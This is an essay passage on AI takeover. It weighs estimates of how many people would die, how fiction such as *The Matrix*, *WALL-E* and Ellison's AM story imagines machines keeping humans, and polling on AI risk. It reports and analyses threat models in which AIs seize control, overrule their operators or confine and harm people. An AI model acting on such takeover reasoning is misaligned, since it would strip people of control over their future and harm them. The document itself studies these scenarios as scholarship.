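In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and the expected death toll is about half the people now living. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the notes are useful mainly because he explains how he reached his estimates.

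He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would fail to save them. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about 70 percent. He raises this slightly because the AIs might care a good deal more than slightly, which he thinks 30 percent likely, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. He then considers AIs that actively want to kill or transform people, and people who die in the struggle for power.

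| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll, extinction included |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, close to his 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

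0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Christiano also gives a figure of about 50 percent, but his is the chance that a takeover kills billions of people. Greenblatt estimates the average share of people who die, which could be 50 percent even if every takeover killed either everyone or no one.

AIs might spare people because they care about them, or because another party would reward them for it. Greenblatt thinks an AI that spreads through space could meet aliens who care about species like ours and would give it something in return for having kept humanity alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would want and act as if they had made a deal. For instance, an AI might spare people because it suspects it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs that do. Only a few such parties would have to care, because keeping humans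 alive would take so few resources.

Soares calls one version of the acausal argument "mumbojumbo", but he finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens. On their website, he and Yudkowsky call this the most plausible way they know of for humanity to survive a takeover. The aliens might then keep the recorded people in a digital zoo, and it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

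A slight motive to keep humans alive can fail in several ways. An impatient AI would count delay as a much greater loss. If it valued next year 1 percent less than this year, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 1,200 of the future's value, a hundred million times the loss in galaxies. Competing AIs might be unable to spare anyone if the one that stopped to protect people lost to the others. An AI might also never act on the motive. Companies and governments are bad at carrying out very small aims that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, though Greenblatt thinks AIs might be better at it.

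Most of the result depends on the 85 percent. One reader replied to Greenblatt that they couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 to 15 percent. They reasoned that developers who managed to make an AI care about people properly would probably also have prevented the takeover. If we replace the 85 percent with 15 and keep a 15 percent chance that the motive fails, the chance that it exists and is enough drops to about 13 percent. Industry would then kill a large share of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

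Greenblatt's definitions matter too. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them drastically without their informed consent, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. The humanoids' patients in *With Folded Hands* would therefore count as dead. But he counts people as survivors if the AI keeps them in a shelter while it boils the oceans.

The shelter would take fewer resources than saving the Earth, though Greenblatt thinks either would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI has. Running people as digital minds might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to keep people alive would presumably choose one of the options that use fewer resources, so the survivors may well live in something like a zoo.

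### Levin's forecast

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin forecast a much lower chance that only part of humanity would survive. He thinks people would fight desperately if an AI began to boil the oceans, and would either stop it early or force it to exterminate them. Modern societies also tend to hold out and then fail suddenly. In a pandemic, for example, hospitals keep most patients alive until they run out of beds and staff, and then the death rate soars.

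Levin compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of crashes is violent enough to kill half the passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest. He thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill many people but spare the rest.

He gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny fraction of people surviving in "zoo-like conditions". He gives an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. He says this implies that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation.

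The first three figures add up to 100 percent, so they cover every future he considers, including those in which no AI takes over. Only the 89 percent assumes a takeover. Levin doesn't show how he gets from one to the other, but his result follows if the 29 and 8 percent are the takeovers and the middle group loses half its people on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89

On this reading, he assumes that almost no AI takes over without killing many people. If 10 of his 63 percentage points were nearly bloodless takeovers, the 89 percent would fall to about 70. Tegmark's benevolent dictator and AUTO on the *Axiom* would both be examples of such takeovers. Levin's argument about people fighting back is weaker for an AI that rules without threatening them, because many might never notice the takeover.

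His 29 percent also can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 percent. As a share of takeovers, it becomes 29 out of 37, or about 78 percent, and that includes an unknown proportion of zoo scenarios. Whether zoos are grouped with extinction matters a great deal to the survivors, and perhaps to their descendants, but it makes little difference to the death toll. If a million people survived in captivity, more than 99.9 percent of humanity would still have died.

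### Is a zoo still a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that confining humanity to a "terrarium" while an AI uses the rest of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because people could have filled the stars with life. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, humanity could otherwise reach about four billion galaxies. People might live very well on the small share an AI left them, but it would limit their numbers, how far they could develop and how long they could last.

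People who never expected to own a galaxy may find this loss hard to feel. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a more immediate reason for concern. It counts a takeover as a catastrophe if it costs humanity control of its future or deprives people of the power to lead flourishing lives, even if nobody dies. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that a superintelligence might find it trivial, fun and moral to set up a "zoo" or Garden of Eden for all humans, or at least all the "good" ones. Limiting it to "good" humans is alarming because the AI would decide who is good.

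The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the fullest argument against even a pleasant zoo in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He starts from Minsky's remark about pets and applies Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. In Pettit's account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the other's interests. This is true even if it never interferes. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house freely, but only as long as the owner allows it.

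Sparrow argues that people would not be free even under a friendly AI that interfered only for their good. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it and ultimately overthrow whoever holds it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. He thinks people would learn to pander to it as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them would not satisfy him, because it would still be able to. He admits that this case strains ordinary ideas of freedom.

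With this argument, Sparrow explains what all zoos have in common, including the comfortable ones, but not how bad captivity is compared with death. Most people would probably rather be a well-treated pet than dead, and he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets. Whether captivity is better than extinction would depend a great deal on the zoo. A captive population that has kept its memories and can have children might one day regain some control if its keeper failed. However, Greenblatt notes that an AI might hold people to threaten somebody who cares about them, and expects that this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

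### Why the answer may not change much

Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano all say that their estimates make little difference to what people should do now. Greenblatt thinks people should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of humanity or 90 percent. If a takeover had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected toll would be about 200 million deaths in the first case and about 740 million in the second, and either would justify an enormous effort to prevent it. Christiano calls the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 percent. He also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, which survival alone wouldn't ensure.

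Soares reaches the same conclusion by considering the loss of the universe outside the zoo. He said he hadn't thought much about whether people would end up dead, in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid, because it "doesn't much matter" compared with that loss.

Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that if extinction isn't nearly certain, telling people it is would frighten them into supporting a cause for false reasons. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and said he did expect people to die. He also suspected that people who say they care only about their own families' lives would change their minds if they thought about it.

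Shulman is right that the difference matters to the people concerned, and it could affect some of their decisions. Someone with a fatal illness who hopes AI will find a cure might accept a 5 percent risk of dying in a takeover but not a 20 percent risk. If slight concern is often enough to save people, developers also have good reason to try to instil some that would last even if the rest of their work failed. Soares thinks this would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks AI may well acquire slight concern even if no one manages to instil it, though he still thinks a takeover would have an even chance of killing billions.

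## What the stories share and why storytellers return to them

The table answers the first section's four questions for the six main stories. *AI 2027* is left out because it is a forecast.

| Story | Why people are alive | Who rules | What the machines use people for | What people know and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With Folded Hands* (1947) | The Prime Directive orders the humanoids to guard them | One computer, the Central | Nothing | They know who rules, but can't refuse the service or escape it |
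| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Colossus wants to prevent war and needs workers | One computer, after two merge | Labour, and hostages | They know after the broadcast, and obey under threat |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Most aren't; the rest hide or fight | Skynet | A few prisoners load bodies | They know, and they eventually win the war |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | The machines farm them | One machine civilisation | Energy, according to Morpheus | Almost nobody in the pods knows, and the machines decide how many people to grow there |
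| *I, Robot* (2004) | VIKI has its own reading of the Three Laws | VIKI | Nothing | They find out when robots order them indoors |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | The ship's robots follow old orders to serve them | AUTO | Nothing | They know where they are, but not that AUTO overrules the captain |

In every case, power ends up in one place. Even Colossus and Guardian, which start as rivals, soon merge. Researchers also describe futures with many competing AIs or with nobody in control, but none of the six stories depicts one.

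The stories differ more over why the machines keep people alive. The humanoids, VIKI and the robots of the *Axiom* get nothing from people and look after them because of instructions that people wrote. Colossus has such instructions too, but it also needs a workforce. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) treats *The Terminator* as the standard plot, in which a self-aware AI tries to destroy humanity, and lists Colossus, VIKI and the humanoids as variations in which the AI aims to imprison people to end conflict. This is accurate for Colossus, but it leaves out most of what the humanoids do, which includes restricting things unrelated to war, such as skates.

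No machine in the table keeps people because they are interesting to look at, which is Tegmark's first route to the zoo. Storytellers tend to give that motive to aliens. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five* (1969), aliens keep the hero in a furnished home in a zoo, where crowds come to watch him. Aliens need a reason to bother with people, while fictional machines usually have one already because people built them to do a job.

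### Five people kept to suffer

Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) adds hatred, a motive that none of the six machines has. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a supercomputer to run a world war that has become too complicated for people. The American computer becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, names itself AM and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It has kept the five alive underground for 109 years to torture them. It half starves them, alters their bodies and minds, and stops them from killing themselves.

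Ellison said in an interview that AM is conscious and has great powers but is still only metal and electronics, so it can't go anywhere or do anything. It takes revenge on humans for putting it in this position.

AM needs its captives, and they use this against it. They walk a hundred miles to ice caves to look for canned food, but when they find the cans, they have nothing to open them with. One man attacks another in despair. Ted, the narrator, realises that AM can stop them from killing themselves but not from killing each other. He and the woman, Ellen, kill the other three with spikes of ice, and then he kills her. AM can't bring the dead back. It turns Ted into a soft, slow creature that has no mouth and can't harm itself, and keeps him for ever.

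Butler thought that people would be safe as long as machines had a use for them. AM's only use for people is to hurt them, so its captives would be better off if it had no use for them. Hawking's objection that real AI would be competent rather than malicious applies much more to AM than to Skynet.

The web series *The Amazing Digital Circus*, which began in 2023 and continued through 2025, draws loosely on Ellison but has a much kinder keeper. An AI ringmaster called Caine runs a virtual circus whose human performers can't leave and can't remember their own names. Caine invents adventures for them because those who lose hope go mad and turn into monsters. The adventures are almost exactly what zoos call enrichment, but they work badly because Caine has little idea what people enjoy.

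In the film *Mercy* (2026), a detective wakes up strapped to a chair and has ninety minutes to convince an AI judge that he didn't murder his wife. Boyd calls this "procedural doom" in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*. The AI rules only a courtroom, and people gave it that job, so this is a long way from a takeover. But the detective's position resembles Forbin's, because he helped promote the system that now holds him.

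### What a plot needs

The simplest explanation for all these survivors is that a story needs characters. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), asks readers when they last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. He thinks such an ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes fight off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen on screen, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good plots. Bostrom suggests correcting for this by giving more weight to boring possibilities, which he says might also raise estimates of the total risk, presumably because the heroes of films tend to win.

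Studios' choices about which stories to film could have a large effect. Suppose writers think of a hundred AI takeovers. In sixty the machines win within hours, in thirty they win so gradually that nobody notices, and in ten there is a long war. If studios film one in a hundred of the sudden victories, one in ten of the gradual ones and half of the wars, wars make up 10 percent of the ideas but 58 percent of the films. A viewer who took the films as a sample of what could happen would be badly wrong, even if every film was plausible.

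*Governing Boring Apocalypses* finds a similar bias among researchers who study catastrophes. They often picture a single event with a clear path to extinction, and may overlook disasters that build up from many processes, none of which seems alarming by itself. Gradual disempowerment would be one such disaster.

Films tend to use machines with bodies, as one would expect if plots need an opponent that the audience can see. Saffari and colleagues (2021) studied the robots in the 134 science-fiction films with the highest ratings on IMDb. *Position*, a 2024 paper on exaggerated claims about AI, reports that 74 of the 108 AI robots were humanoid, and 68 of those could interact with people at almost a human level. An actor can play such a robot, and the hero can physically fight it. But highly rated films show what audiences like, which may differ from what filmmakers usually make.

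Plots should also give people a chance to win. Boyd classified 157 films by their endings and found that people avert the threat in 81, the machines win completely in 20, and the other 56 have no threat of this kind. People therefore win in about four out of five films that have a threat. Boyd counts being enslaved, trapped or permanently ruled as complete defeat, so the zookeeper scenario would qualify.

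This is one writer's count and needs some caution. The article also gives the size of the dataset as 61 films, and it puts complete defeats at about one in nine, though 20 out of 157 is closer to one in eight. It defines a category for threats still unresolved at the end, but the totals omit it. Some classifications are also debatable. Boyd considers the threat in *The Terminator* more or less averted, although most people are dead in the only future the film shows.

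Drawing up a fair list of films is difficult. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of how robots and AI behave in science fiction, got its list by asking a language model to recall suitable works. The list includes *A Trip to the Moon* (1902), which has no robots, and a film called *Algorithmic Justice League*, which is the name of an organisation. The director listed for that film made a documentary in which the organisation's founder appears.

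*With Folded Hands*, *Colossus* and Ellison's story all end in defeat, so a takeover story doesn't have to end in human victory. It does seem to need some hope of victory, like that offered by Sledge's beam or Forbin's dummy triggers. Some of the pressure for happier endings probably comes from editors and audiences, as it did with Williamson's sequel and the closing credits of *WALL-E*.

*Transcendence* (2014) shows how hard it is to write a believable ending when the machine is too powerful. A dead scientist's uploaded mind can heal the sick, take control of their bodies and spread microscopic machines through the rain. People defeat it with a computer virus, which it accepts because his dying wife asks it to. Critics have cited the film as an example of Hollywood's insistence on a human victory, however implausible. The ending is at least consistent with the machine's power, since nobody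 in the film could have beaten it without its consent.

*The Terminator* has survivors, a visible opponent and a war that people can win, even though its machines are trying to kill everyone. The demands of plot therefore don't explain why so many fictional machines guard or farm people instead.

### Zoos, farms and nurseries

Nobody has ever lived under a superintelligence, so writers have to imagine such a life from something they know. Zoos, farms and pets are an obvious model because everybody has seen animals that live under people. The comparison is just as obvious outside fiction. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) describes a television interview with Soares in which the presenter compared people's future to that of the ants in her kitchen, which she poisons even though she doesn't hate them.

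The same article suggests that "human farming", in which machines breed, use and slaughter people, could be worse than extinction. It argues that AI is learning from human writing that it is acceptable for the more intelligent to exploit the less intelligent. Rise for Animals is an animal rights group that wants readers to be kinder to animals now. Its scenario is no more plausible as a forecast than the pods in *The Matrix*, but it convincingly explains where the fear comes from. People know in detail how a stronger species can treat a weaker one from the way they treat animals every day.

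*The Matrix* fits this explanation well, with its fields of people and its lost "crops". So does Colossus's planning of Forbin's diet and exercise. But *With Folded Hands* and *WALL-E* resemble a nursery more than a farm. The humanoids offer Underhill soft plastic blocks, and Williamson later traced the story to the crib in which his mother kept him too long. In *WALL-E*, Stanton wanted the passengers of the *Axiom* to be big babies.

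Writers know the nursery even better than the zoo because they were once children. Its rules make sense because the child will grow up, and good parents gradually stop enforcing them, whereas the humanoids never intend to stop. Much of what is disturbing in these two stories comes from seeing adults live under rules that are tolerable only if they are temporary.

Neither model includes a maker ruled by his own creation, as Sledge and Forbin are. Sheep didn't design the farmer, and children don't build their parents, so storytellers have had to look elsewhere for that figure.

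### Servants who become masters

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots. Čapek's brother Josef suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The robots in the play are made of artificial flesh rather than metal. A factory on an island assembles them as cheap workers and sells them all over the world. Its managers think it absurd to pay them, since robots don't like anything and so have nothing to buy.

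Ten years later, the world economy depends on robots and people have almost stopped having children. Helena, who once came to the island to campaign for the robots' rights, burns the only instructions for making them. The robots then revolt and kill everyone in the factory except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Without the instructions they can't make more robots, so they beg Alquist to rediscover the method, even if he has to dissect some of them. The robots search the world for other people who could help him, but find that they have killed everyone else.

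The robots keep the last man alive for his labour, as people had kept them. He is the only human they manage, but the play contains the whole reversal that later stories rework. Ironically, the robots have also destroyed the one species that knew how to make them. They escape extinction only because two of them fall in love, and Alquist sends the pair off as a new Adam and Eve.

Writers still modelled their fears of machines on industrial labour when electronic computers arrived. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes 1940s journalists who feared people would become "degenerate serfs", or "moronic button-pushers, lever-pullers, and dial-watchers" in the service of an "aristocracy of super-minds". Most of this vocabulary comes from feudalism and the factory. The journalists knew very little about what computers would do, and described them in terms of the familiar experience of working for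 somebody else.

*With Folded Hands* also resembles an account of colonial rule. Strangers arrive from far away with better technology, persuade the inhabitants to sign over their property, put assistants in the courts and take over the teaching of children. They say all this is for the inhabitants' own good. Williamson gave other reasons for writing it, so he may not have had colonies in mind. H. G. Wells did in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), which compares the Martian invasion of England with what European settlers had done to the people of Tasmania.

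The history of slavery and empire explains how people imagine being ruled by machines better than it explains why the machines would want to rule. If the stories are about slavery, their machines should have a grievance, but only some do. Čapek's robots have one, and so does B1-66ER in the history of the Matrix, which kills an owner who means to scrap it. AM has a grievance of a sort, though nobody could have put it right. The humanoids, Colossus, VIKI and AUTO resent nothing and are doing what they take to be their jobs.

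The history also affects whose fears get into films. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler observes that most stories about AI are written for and by young, white men. People who are used to having control may see losing it as the end of the world. Testing this would require comparing these stories with ones by writers whose families remember being owned or ruled by others.

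A study of more than fifty films about human-level AI, summarized in The Conversation (2024), found that the setting of the fear changes with the decade, from the Cold War in the 1950s to the space race, then video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The fear that machines will become our masters stays much the same. This counts against tying the stories too closely to any one period's anxieties, including those about the assembly line.

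Artificial servants are in any case much older than factories. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, describe Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. Talos is an automatic defence system that does its duty. (Colossus chooses Crete for its new headquarters in the film, though not in the novel, which may be a coincidence.)

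### A hope and its matching fear

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sort what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. Roughly, each hope comes true while people control the machines, and the paired fear comes true if they lose control. The examples in the last column come from the stories above.

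| Hope | Matching fear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | The humanoids guard people's health and operate on the brains of those who are unhappy |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The captain of the *Axiom* has only the morning announcements left to do |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Two passengers talk by video while floating side by side |
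| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers | The Americans build Colossus to deter the Soviet Union |

These four fears explain why humans survive in these stories in a way that the needs of a plot can't. Only an uprising could leave everyone dead. The other three fears, of becoming redundant, lonely or altered beyond recognition, require people to be alive. A writer who starts from the hope of an easy life and asks how it could go wrong will arrive at something like the *Axiom* in *WALL-E* without considering extermination.

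The scheme sorts stories about AI very well, but it is hard to think of one that wouldn't fit somewhere in it. Ellison's story and *The Terminator* both belong under dominance and uprising, for example, and the scheme gives no way to predict that one machine will torture people and the other shoot them, or which stories writers will choose to tell.

Dihal has since suggested that the hopes bring the fears with them because machines would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope, and those same qualities would allow them to choose not to do it. Čapek's robots and AM fit this explanation, but the humanoids don't, because they never choose to refuse. They keep giving people the safety and leisure they hoped for until nothing else is left. In stories about managed humans, the problem is often, as it is here, that the hope comes true.

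Writers also copy each other, which may account for more of the repetition than any of these theories. In an essay for the Olaf Stapledon Centre for Speculative Futures (2021), the novelist Tricia Sullivan says that science fiction writers use earlier examples as shorthand. A writer can put a godlike AI into a story without explaining how it got there, because readers have seen one before. Williamson was answering Asimov, the film *I, Robot* borrowed from Asimov, and *The Amazing Digital Circus* borrows from Ellison.

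### Can a story be evidence?

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a question about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. Viewers cite the films as if they were history, objecting that building a very smart computer led to a nuclear war last time. They do this even though they don't believe the films are prophecies, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*.

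His main argument is that each detail a novelist adds makes a story more vivid but less likely. Forecasters can say that they don't know, or give one outcome a 60 percent chance and another 40, but novelists have to choose one and add details that make it feel real. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all ten coming true is one in 1,024. Someone who asks whether AI will put people in pods has skipped most of the work, which is to find a reason to consider pods among the countless other possibilities.

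The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, takes a more favourable view. He thinks the kind of imagination that goes into science fiction is likely to be extremely important for understanding the range of possible futures. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he used two old stories to explain the danger of giving a powerful machine a slightly wrong goal. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and "found out that he should have been more precise" when he tried to eat lunch. The Sorcerer's Apprentice makes a similar mistake.

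This is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning, because Price's argument would be just as good without Midas. A machine that pursues a badly stated goal with great power will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out, and the king only makes this easy to remember. By contrast, without *The Matrix* there would be no particular reason to expect its pods. A reader can test any of these stories by asking whether its argument holds without the fiction. The humanoids pass, since a rule that gives no weight to freedom leads to absurd bans even outside a novelette. Asimov's Laws are harder to judge. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge article, calls them a storytelling device and is alarmed that a US Navy report referred to them. Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways, so they are poorly suited to be a safety standard.

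Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* defends stories because people are generally good at understanding them but bad at statistics and complex risks, and because stories can hold ambiguity and contradiction. The project it describes, Future Tense Fiction, asks an expert to respond in writing to each story it commissions. This is a practical answer to Yudkowsky, because the expert can supply the doubts and alternatives that the writer had to leave out. Films can also draw people into research. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, told Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* that he was hooked when he saw *2001* on television as a teenager.

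Yudkowsky's most serious worry was that remembered stories take the place of thinking. Knowing more stories ought to help, since a person who knows the humanoids, AM and the captain of the *Axiom* is less likely to assume that every dangerous machine resembles Skynet. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the director of Price's centre, made a related point in the same Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews. He feared that a few film plots, each with its arc and protagonist, would limit people to a small set of scenarios that may not be the most realistic. More reading can't fully solve this, because some possibilities are rare throughout the genre. A person could know all six stories in the table and never have imagined a world in which many AIs compete, none is in charge, and people still lose control.

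## What films do to public views of AI risk

If remembered films take the place of thinking about AI, as Yudkowsky feared, they should have some visible effect on public opinion. Most Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76 percent against 54). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and describes the danger that AI could escape that control as "once the stuff of science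 fiction".

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63 percent, for February. But opinion has fluctuated. According to Gallup (2026), 40 percent of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good, 31 percent thought so in 2025, and 39 percent do now. Memories of *The Terminator* can hardly explain a fall and a rise within three years, though they might affect how people interpret the news.

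### Extinction or loss of control

Few polls distinguish between human extinction and life under machines. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports a US poll from late 2025 that comes close. In it, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least 10 percent must therefore have thought loss of control likely without thinking the same of destruction, and the share could be as high as 47 percent. The poll didn't ask what would happen to people after they lost control, so it doesn't distinguish respondents who imagined the *Axiom* from those who imagined Tegmark's zoo.

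In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must have thought both this and AI becoming too advanced to control were likely. The two beliefs are barely compatible, since Colossus could have ruled by threat without being very clever. More probably, many people judged each statement separately.

Poll results also depend on the wording and the sample. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely in mid-2026, about half the share in the other poll. Only 6 percent of the voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all the voters, left AI out of their top two. They may not believe it very firmly, or they may see no way to prevent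 it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans to rate reasons for not building it. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that the strongest reasons all concerned extinction, human enfeeblement or the concentration of power. Enfeeblement is roughly what happens to the passengers in *WALL-E*, so the public takes seriously at least one future in which machines manage humans. But the institute chose the reasons, and people might not have thought of enfeeblement themselves.

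Knowing more about AI doesn't reliably make people less afraid of it. In its full analysis of that survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who scored well on a test of what AI can do were more likely than others to consider the risks a good reason not to build it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. The experts, by contrast, saw lower risks and greater benefits across 71 scenarios, including one in which AI regards humans as a threat. Experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, so the gap doesn't prove that ignorance or films made the public afraid.

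### Eight ideas about AI in Britain

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the fullest survey of attitudes to the stories themselves. A market research firm questioned 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The survey described, in one sentence each, the four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. Respondents rated how they felt about each idea, and how likely they thought it was, on ten-point scales. The table counts only answers in the three points at the relevant end of each scale.

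| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The four best-known ideas are also the four that people thought most likely. Perhaps hearing an idea often makes it seem plausible, or perhaps plausible ideas spread more widely. Concern follows a different pattern. Only 20 percent of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company to each other's, but this worried as many respondents as the much better-known idea that machines will replace people. It seems that people can fear a future the first time they hear it described, without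 having seen a film about it.

The survey described "uprising" as the possibility that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. The description doesn't mention killing, or even a revolt, so the 45 percent who were concerned could have been imagining anything from Skynet to a benevolent dictator.

The survey didn't ask people what they had watched, but it did ask them to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25 percent mentioned robots, which Cave and colleagues think may partly reflect how films show AI. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title closely matches the term in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. The low number isn't strong evidence that films don't influence views of AI, because people often forget where they got an idea.

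In a survey by Cave and colleagues, 39 percent of people in the groups with lower incomes and less education had heard of the idea of an AI uprising, compared with 47 percent of the rest. This surprised the researchers, because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator, so their readers should know the idea particularly well. The survey also found that 62 percent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, which could help explain why American voters who expect extinction don't make it a priority.

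### Do science fiction fans fear AI more?

Most Americans have seen at least one of these films, which makes their influence hard to measure. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang et al., 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of Americans had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Those who have seen none probably differ from viewers in other ways too, so researchers tend to compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch a little.

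In one representative survey of 1,541 Americans, about 26 percent had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, and exposure to science fiction predicted that fear. Differences by sex, age, education and income were small. Other surveys suggest the opposite. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people in a representative American panel who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, science fiction viewers were also more supportive of uploading human minds to computers, which television often presents as a nightmare. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.27 points more support on a five-point scale, after controlling for age, politics, religion and other differences.

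None of these surveys can show whether the films changed anyone's mind. People who enjoy thinking about technology may watch more science fiction, and so may people who already find it frightening. Suppose that films have no effect, that half the population is wary of technology, and that 60 percent of the wary fear AI, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. If 60 percent of the wary and 40 percent of the others watch a lot of science fiction, then 44 percent of heavy viewers will fear AI, compared with 36 percent of light viewers. A survey would find this gap of eight percentage points even though films did not cause it.

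Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019 and found that worry about AI was more common in the richer countries, while people in Brazil, India and Nigeria were more enthusiastic. Films don't easily explain this difference, because Hollywood's killer robots are familiar in all eight countries. The samples came from online panels, which overrepresent city dwellers in poorer countries, so some of the enthusiasm may reflect the views of people with good internet connections rather than those of the whole population.

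The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect in an experiment they describe in an article for Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots just before they gave their opinion. The researchers also varied whether the survey used the phrase "killer robots".

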